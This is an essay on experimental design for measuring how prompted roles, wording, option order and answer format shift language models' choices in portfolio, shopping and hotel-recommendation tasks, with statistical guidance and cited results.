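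Researchers could estimate a model's trade-offs in a role on one task and use them to predict its choices in the same role on another task. These predictions would have to be better than predictions based on the model's default trade-offs. Gilg and colleagues held their probe to a similar standard. The comparison with the default matters because roles often have a lot in common. Without it, a model that splits everything evenly in every role would pass the test, even though the role had changed nothing.

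The facts also have to be the same for both roles. A recommender that prefers refundable tickets because it doesn't know the customer's plans has different information from a human who knows their own, but not necessarily a different objective. The test shouldn't require exactly the same number in every task, because people's attitudes to risk also vary between domains, as Buchanan and Foster point out. A more cautious role should make the model more cautious across tasks, but not necessarily by the same amount in each.

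The test is most informative when the role does not specify how to make the trade-off. A model told to be cautious may well be cautious in everything, but its apparent objective has then changed only because the instruction specified the new one. The human and recommender roles do not specify the trade-off, so a difference that carried over would have to come from what the model associates with those roles.

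None of these studies applies this test to those two roles, and it would be a demanding test for GPT-4. GPT-4's average parameters in the 2024 portfolio experiment imply that the coin toss is worth about $57 to it as a human and $55 as a recommender. The roles would lead to different choices on that toss only if the guaranteed amount fell between those two figures, where the decision is close and irrelevant details have the most influence.

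## How to measure the effect of a role

To measure the effect of a role, researchers have to change only the role, which the 2024 portfolio experiment did not do. A better experiment mostly needs more versions of the same prompt, which a short program can assemble from parts.

### Eight versions of one prompt

Identity, beneficiary and authority each have two values in the original comparison, which makes eight combinations. Each prompt takes one sentence from every row of this table:

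| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | You are a human. | You are an AI system. |
| Beneficiary | You receive the payoff. | A customer receives the payoff. |
| Authority | Your answer is final. | Your answer is a recommendation, and someone else makes the final decision. |

The rest of the prompt stays the same: "Divide 100 points between assets A and B. Only one of them will pay, and each is equally likely to be the one. A returns 50 cents per point and B returns 90. Choose the division that whoever receives the payoff would like most. Reply with the number of points for B."

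The sentences are deliberately bare because a test of identity shouldn't also vary flattery or expertise. They therefore leave out phrases such as "our valuable customers" and "trained for phishing detection." All eight prompts should present the same rounds in the same format, and the model should see its earlier answers in all of them or in none. Two of the combinations are unusual, because people who receive a payoff rarely just recommend. An example is a client who tells a fund manager what to buy but leaves the decision to the manager.

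Suppose a model puts these numbers of points in the better asset:

| | Own payoff, decides | Own payoff, advises | Customer's payoff, decides | Customer's payoff, advises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66 | 64 | 60 | 58 |
| AI | 65 | 63 | 59 | 57 |

The original comparison would use only the first and last of these numbers, 66 and 57, a difference of 9 points. With all eight, researchers can estimate the effect of each part by averaging over the other two. The four human cells average 1 point more than the four AI cells. Having the model choose for itself instead of for a customer adds 6 points, and having it decide instead of advise adds 2. In this example, the beneficiary accounts for most of the difference, although the two roles are named for their identities.

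The effect of who benefits may depend on the model's role. A model might treat its own payoff and a customer's differently when it acts as an AI, but alike when it acts as a human. Mikaelson and colleagues couldn't test this, because they never told their models to act as humans. In the eight-cell design, this pattern would appear as a beneficiary effect in the AI row only.

### Three prompts for comparison

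The experiment also needs a prompt that gives the task but no role, to show which role moves the model away from its default behavior. Guler and colleagues did not include one.

Another prompt should contain an irrelevant role, such as "You are left-handed" or "You live on the third floor", which gives the model no reason to change its investment. If this role still moves the choice by 4 points, a 5-point effect of "You are a human" is little evidence that the human role itself matters.

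A further prompt should state the objective outright, for example "Choose the division with the highest average payoff". If this doesn't change the model's choices, either the model already had that objective or it can't do the task, and the experiment would be unlikely to detect a subtler influence from a role. If the choices do change, the role's effect can be compared with the size of that change.

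*UtilityMax Prompting* (Marom, 2026) tested three ways of stating an objective. Three models received a user's ratings of 100 films, then picked ten films from the next 50 the user had watched. A pick counted as correct only if the film was both a comedy and a romance and the user had rated it at least 4 out of 5. One prompt said that the user was in the mood for comedy and romance movies, and a more forceful one ruled out anything outside these genres. The third told the model to predict the user's rating of a film, estimate the probability that it was a comedy and the probability that it was a romance, and maximize the product of all three.

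| Correct picks | Plain | Forceful | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 42% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 52% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% | 45% | 50% |

Emphasis made little difference, while the formula helped all three models. Marom credits the formal notation, but the formula also specified whether a film had to belong to both genres or just one, which the other prompts did not, and it came with an instruction to score each candidate separately. A plain sentence with the same content might have worked as well, so a role experiment should make its stated objective specific.

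A stated objective can also have too much influence. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), models chose between two products in an online store. When told that the user highly valued experts' recommendations, six of the models almost always bought the recommended product and largely ignored price and ratings. The effect of a stated objective is therefore closer to an upper limit on a role's effect than to its typical size.

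### Separating taste from noise

A role can make an AI model's choices less predictable without changing its objective. Suppose a logit choice model of its hotel bookings gives each unit of rating a weight of 1.6 and each unit of price a weight of −0.8. A hotel that is one unit better and one unit more expensive than another then scores 0.8 higher, and the AI model picks it 69% of the time. In a different role, the weights are 0.8 and −0.4, so the difference in score shrinks to 0.4 and the share falls to 60%. The noise has doubled, but the objective is the same because the AI model is still willing to pay 2 units of price for a unit of rating.

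A real change in taste could produce the same 60%:

| | Weight on rating | Weight on price | Willingness to pay | Picks the hotel one unit better and one dearer | Picks the hotel one unit better and two dearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First role | 1.6 | −0.8 | 2 | 69% | 50% |
| Second role, more noise | 0.8 | −0.4 | 2 | 60% | 50% |
| Second role, new taste | 1.6 | −1.2 | 1.33 | 60% | 31% |

The last column separates the two explanations. Researchers therefore need many menus in which rating and price vary independently, and they should compare the ratios of the weights across roles, not the weights themselves.

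*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) provides real data for such a comparison. AI models shopped on a mock website that showed eight products at a time, with randomly varied positions, prices, ratings, review counts and tags. The researchers then repeated the experiment with instructions that included the sentence "The user is price sensitive." In the table, the price increase that offsets a better rating comes from dividing the published weights.

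| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on price, default | −1.7 | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| Weight on price, price-sensitive user | −5.6 | −9.2 | −6.6 |
| Price increase that offsets 0.1 more stars, default | 32% | 64% | 34% |
| The same, price-sensitive user | 4% | 5% | 2% |

Under the new instructions, the weight on price rose three- to sixfold while the weight on ratings fell by 45% to 75%. A drop in noise would have increased both weights in the same proportion, so the instructions changed the trade-off between price and ratings. A role instruction that changes the apparent objective should also change the relative weights, though probably by less.

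### Why wordings set the sample size

An experiment that uses only one wording per role, like the phishing test, can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of the wording, no matter how many times the researchers run it.

Suppose they write *W* wordings for each role and call the model *n* times with each. The standard error of the difference between the roles, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate from the true value, is

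$$SE=\sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma_w^2}{W}+\frac{\sigma_c^2}{Wn}\right)}$$

Here σ<sub>w</sub> is the standard deviation between wordings of the same role, and σ<sub>c</sub> is the standard deviation between repeated answers to one wording. More calls shrink only the second term. If σ<sub>w</sub> is 5 points and σ<sub>c</sub> is 10, the results are:

| Wordings per role | Calls per wording | Calls per role | Standard error |
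|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 2.6 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1.6 points |

With ten wordings per role, the standard error never falls below about 2.2 points, however many calls are made. The usual significance test would then miss a true role effect of 5 points about four times in ten. Using about 17 wordings per role would reduce the misses to two in ten, and detecting an effect of 2 points equally reliably would take about 100. A hundred calls spread over a hundred wordings are more informative than ten thousand calls spread over ten.

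In the eight-cell design, researchers should count the different sentences for each part. Ten versions of "You are a human" count as ten, even when they appear in four cells. Researchers can also paraphrase the task, but they should use the same paraphrases in every cell so that differences between the paraphrases largely cancel out.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies this reasoning to tests in which language models grade or label text. Conventional standard errors don't account for the choice of prompt and grading model, and in Messing's safety and political examples they were 53% to 70% too small. More data makes this worse, because the margin of error shrinks while the error from the chosen prompt stays the same.

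*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates the trade-off with simulated ratings of 120 written requests. Repeated runs of one prompt on one model agreed closely, at 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. But a coefficient for how well one such rating generalizes to other prompts and models was only 0.74. Four more runs raised it to 0.78, whereas four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. Kishore set the size of each source of variation in advance, so these figures illustrate the method, not the behavior of real models. The article recommends using six to ten paraphrases and having two experts confirm that they mean the same thing.

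The effect of wording varies widely. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compares three equivalent prompts for simulating people in behavioral studies, which begin with phrases such as "You are participating" or "Imagine you are a person". Depending on the model and the study, the choice of prompt changed the score by 1.3 to 13.3 percentage points. Switching between four designs for the simulated participants changed it by 3.2 to 24.4 points. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, by contrast, Messing found that accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four prompts. A small pilot with several wordings can show how much wording matters for a particular experiment before researchers run it in full.

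The analysis also has to account for the wording of the prompts. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends a crossed random-effects model, a regression that treats the prompts or scenarios as a sample from a larger set. It also warns that models often give less varied answers than people, which can make effects look artificially large. If a model always gives away $50 in one role and always $51 in another, a few calls are enough to make the difference statistically significant, even though it is only one dollar and was tested with only one wording of each role.

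Even in a study that uses many wordings, it is a mistake to compare two prompts using only one answer to each, because random variation between answers then looks like an effect of the prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) relates this mistake to the "fixed-effect fallacy" in psychology, in which researchers treat a random sample as if it were the whole population.

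### Position, defaults and answer formats

Features of the task unrelated to the role can easily have larger effects than the role. In the store run by Cherep and colleagues, seeing a product first made GPT-4.1 Nano 89 percentage points more likely to buy it, Claude 3.5 Haiku 35 points less likely, and people 4 points more likely. Order often mattered more when the products were harder to tell apart. Claude Sonnet 4 was 9 points less likely to buy the first product in ordinary pairs, but 38 points less likely when both had the same rating.

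Randomizing the order of the options, with the same mix of orders in every cell, keeps position effects from being mistaken for role effects. But it doesn't make the model respond to anything besides position. GPT-4.1 Nano showed no significant response to price, ratings or recommendations in ordinary pairs, so a role that changed the importance of price would have had almost no visible effect on its choices. A null result from such a model is therefore very weak evidence that roles have no effect.

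Asking the model to ignore position isn't a reliable substitute for randomizing the order of products. Allouah and colleagues added an instruction not to be influenced by a product's position. The table gives the price increase that would cancel out a product's advantage from being in the top row, again calculated from their weights. The last row of the table adds the sentence about the price-sensitive user.

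| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 105% | 97% | 40% |
| Ignore position | 80% | 75% | 23% |
| Ignore position, price-sensitive user | 11% | 7% | −3% |

The researchers report no significant change in position effects for Claude and GPT-4.1 when they added only the first instruction. But Claude's weight on the top row fell from 1.25 to 1.04, which by their own standard errors is too large a drop to be due to chance. The instruction seems to have weakened the position effect without removing it. The same happened when the models received a plain text list instead of a web page. The sentence about price reduced the value of the top row much further, because price then outweighed almost everything else.

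A suggested answer also strongly influences a model's choice. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tested seven models in two games. In one, the model takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a resource it shares with three others. In the other, it contributes up to 30 tokens to a common project. The prompt filled in a number in advance and described it in one of four ways. The table shows how many percentage points this added, on average, to the probability of choosing that number. The last two columns show how often two of the models took 26 tokens when the prompt filled in 26, a choice no sensible strategy recommends.

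| Description of the number | Added probability, taking | Added probability, contributing | GPT-5.4 takes 26 | Qwen3.5 9B takes 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected, but the model can change it | 53 | 41 | 27% | 27% |
| Pre-filled, and the model may keep it or choose another | 70 | 43 | 88% | 90% |
| Shown by default, and the model should select whatever it prefers | 42 | 15 | 50% | 0% |
| Suggested by the system, and the model should choose what it prefers | 70 | 32 | 38% | 90% |

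The study by Montero-Porras and colleagues establishes that a result from one wording can't characterize a model. Changing "pre-selected" to "pre-filled", along with a few words about keeping the number, more than tripled how often GPT-5.4 accepted the number. They also conclude that wording matters more than which model receives it, but their results don't quite establish this. GPT-5.1 took 26 tokens at least 92% of the time under every wording and Llama 3.3 at most 1% of the time, so the model clearly matters too. The four sentences also differ somewhat in meaning, since a suggestion from the system gives a reason to choose a number, unlike permission to choose freely.

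The instructions in a role experiment can accidentally suggest a default answer. If they include a sample answer such as "60 points for A, 40 for B", the model's answers may drift towards those numbers. Researchers should leave such examples out or randomize their numbers.

The answer format can matter as much as the role. In Wang and colleagues' simple games, offering 21 fixed options instead of letting the model answer with any number significantly changed the choices in 11 of 20 comparisons. In the portfolio task, the same change lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average consistency score from 0.953 to 0.853 and Qwen2.5 7B's from 0.980 to 0.902. Wang and colleagues recommend asking for a number whenever the task allows it.

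### A hotel audit as a model

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) follows much of this advice. The researchers asked twelve models to recommend one of five invented hotels to a traveler. They independently randomized the order of the hotels and each hotel's guest rating, number of reviews, date of the latest review, price, chain membership, eco-label and a note that the management answers reviews. If cheap hotels had also tended to have poor ratings, as they might in real data, they could not have measured the effects of price and rating separately.

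Each model was given 3,024 sets of hotels, divided equally among three kinds of traveler and nine wordings of the request. Raising the guest rating from 3.9 to 4.7 made a recommendation 31.6 percentage points more likely, and raising the price from $129 to $249 made it 30 points less likely. The top rating was worth $153 a night when the model chose for a business traveler and $98 when it chose for a family on a budget. Being listed first was worth about $12 a night on average, but position hardly affected most models. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, being first made a recommendation about 26 points more likely.

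The audit also included a control similar to the irrelevant role. Hotels were randomly assigned neutral names, such as "Hotel Arden", that should have made no difference. The names had tiny effects, but with so much data even these were statistically significant. A role experiment of this size would probably also find a significant effect of an irrelevant role such as being left-handed, so researchers should compare effect sizes as well as significance.

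To separate a model's preferences from noise, Baig and colleagues repeated part of the experiment at temperature 0, where a model nearly always gives its most likely answer. The effect of the top rating divided by the effect of the high price was −1.07 at the normal temperature and −1.06 at temperature 0. This ratio should stay about the same if only the noise changes, but the test was easy to pass because there was little noise to remove. At the normal temperature, eight of the eleven models shown the same hotels five times made the same recommendation every time.

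The effects varied little across the nine wordings, with a standard deviation of at most 1.5 points. But the published margins of error are too narrow for conclusions about other wordings, because they were calculated as if these nine were the only ones of interest. The 95% interval for the effect of the top rating is 30.9 to 32.4 points, and it widens to about 30.5 to 32.8 if the nine are treated as a sample of possible wordings. The difference hardly matters for an effect of 32 points, but it could change whether a 2-point role effect can be distinguished from zero.

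In every prompt, the model was an assistant advising a traveler. To study roles, researchers could keep the hotels and replace the introductory sentences with the eight combinations above. They would need more data, because a role that changes the trade-off shows up only as a change in the effect of price or rating. In simulations that Baig and colleagues ran beforehand, the experiment could reliably detect a rating effect of 2.3 points, but a change in that effect with the number of reviews had to be at least 5.4 points to be detected as reliably.

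### Several models and unfamiliar tasks

A role effect found in one model may not appear in its successor. Allouah and colleagues found that the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly disfavored the top row, while the official release that replaced it clearly favored it. The official release also changed under the same name. Its weight on the top row rose from 0.34 to 0.66 between August and September 2025, while the weights for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 hardly changed. Researchers should therefore record the exact version and run all conditions in random order over the same period. If they test the human role in August and the AI role in September, an update could look like a role effect.

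The number of models tested limits what a study can conclude. Kishore distinguishes conclusions about the models in the study from conclusions about language models in general. Differences between models are part of the finding in the first case but a source of error in the second, and three or four models are too few to estimate that error well. Reporting each model's results separately avoids averages that hide opposite effects.

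As in the framing experiments, a model may also recognize the task from its training. Marom suggests that GPT-5.4's lead in the film test may come partly from training on the same public ratings. Wang and colleagues add that multiple-choice answers may lead a model to recall its training data or help it infer the experiment's purpose.

The prompt should therefore avoid words such as "experiment" and "participant". Researchers can run the portfolio task once in its familiar form and once with a new story and unusual numbers, such as a farmer who divides 83 fields between two crops. In a separate conversation, they can ask the model whether it recognizes the task. If the role effect appears only in the familiar version, recognition is a likely cause. Using the same roles in a different task can also test whether a changed objective carries over.

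### Fixing the analysis in advance

Trying another prompt takes little effort, so researchers can keep rewording a role until it has an effect. Messing cites Baumann and colleagues (2025), who examined studies that use language models to label text. Changing the model and prompt led to wrong conclusions for 31% of the hypotheses, and someone who chose the model and prompt deliberately could have reversed the direction of 68% of the significant effects.

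Researchers can guard against this by registering their plan before they collect data. For a role experiment, the plan should list every wording, the models, the main measure and the number of calls. Baig and colleagues fixed twelve hypotheses in advance and published a cryptographic hash of the design, a short code computed from the files that would no longer match them if anyone changed them. They also used Holm's correction, which raises the standard of evidence when a study tests many hypotheses, since some would otherwise pass by chance.

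The plan should also cover invalid answers. Wang and colleagues quote replies in which a model declines to decide because it is an AI language model. A model told that it is human may decline less often. If so, researchers who discard refusals would be comparing nearly all the answers from one role with a selected part of the answers from the other. They should report the share of refusals in each cell.

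Finding no significant difference between two roles doesn't prove them equivalent, because a small or noisy study can miss a real difference. To support a claim of no effect, researchers can choose the smallest difference that would matter and test whether the true effect is smaller. In the most common version of this equivalence test, the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely within the chosen limits. Baig and colleagues set their limits at 1.5 points in either direction. The note that management answers reviews had an effect of 0.1 points, with an interval well inside the limits even after allowing for the nine wordings. This result applies to the average of the twelve models, not to each one.

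For the portfolio task, the limit could be the largest shift that an irrelevant role causes, or the smallest change that would matter to a customer. Suppose the limit is 2 points and the standard deviation between wordings is 5 points, as before. With ten wordings per role, the 90% interval extends almost 4 points in each direction, so the experiment can't establish equivalence even if the two roles give identical averages. Researchers would need about 110 wordings per role to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the roles are equivalent. With a limit of 5 points, about 18 would be enough.
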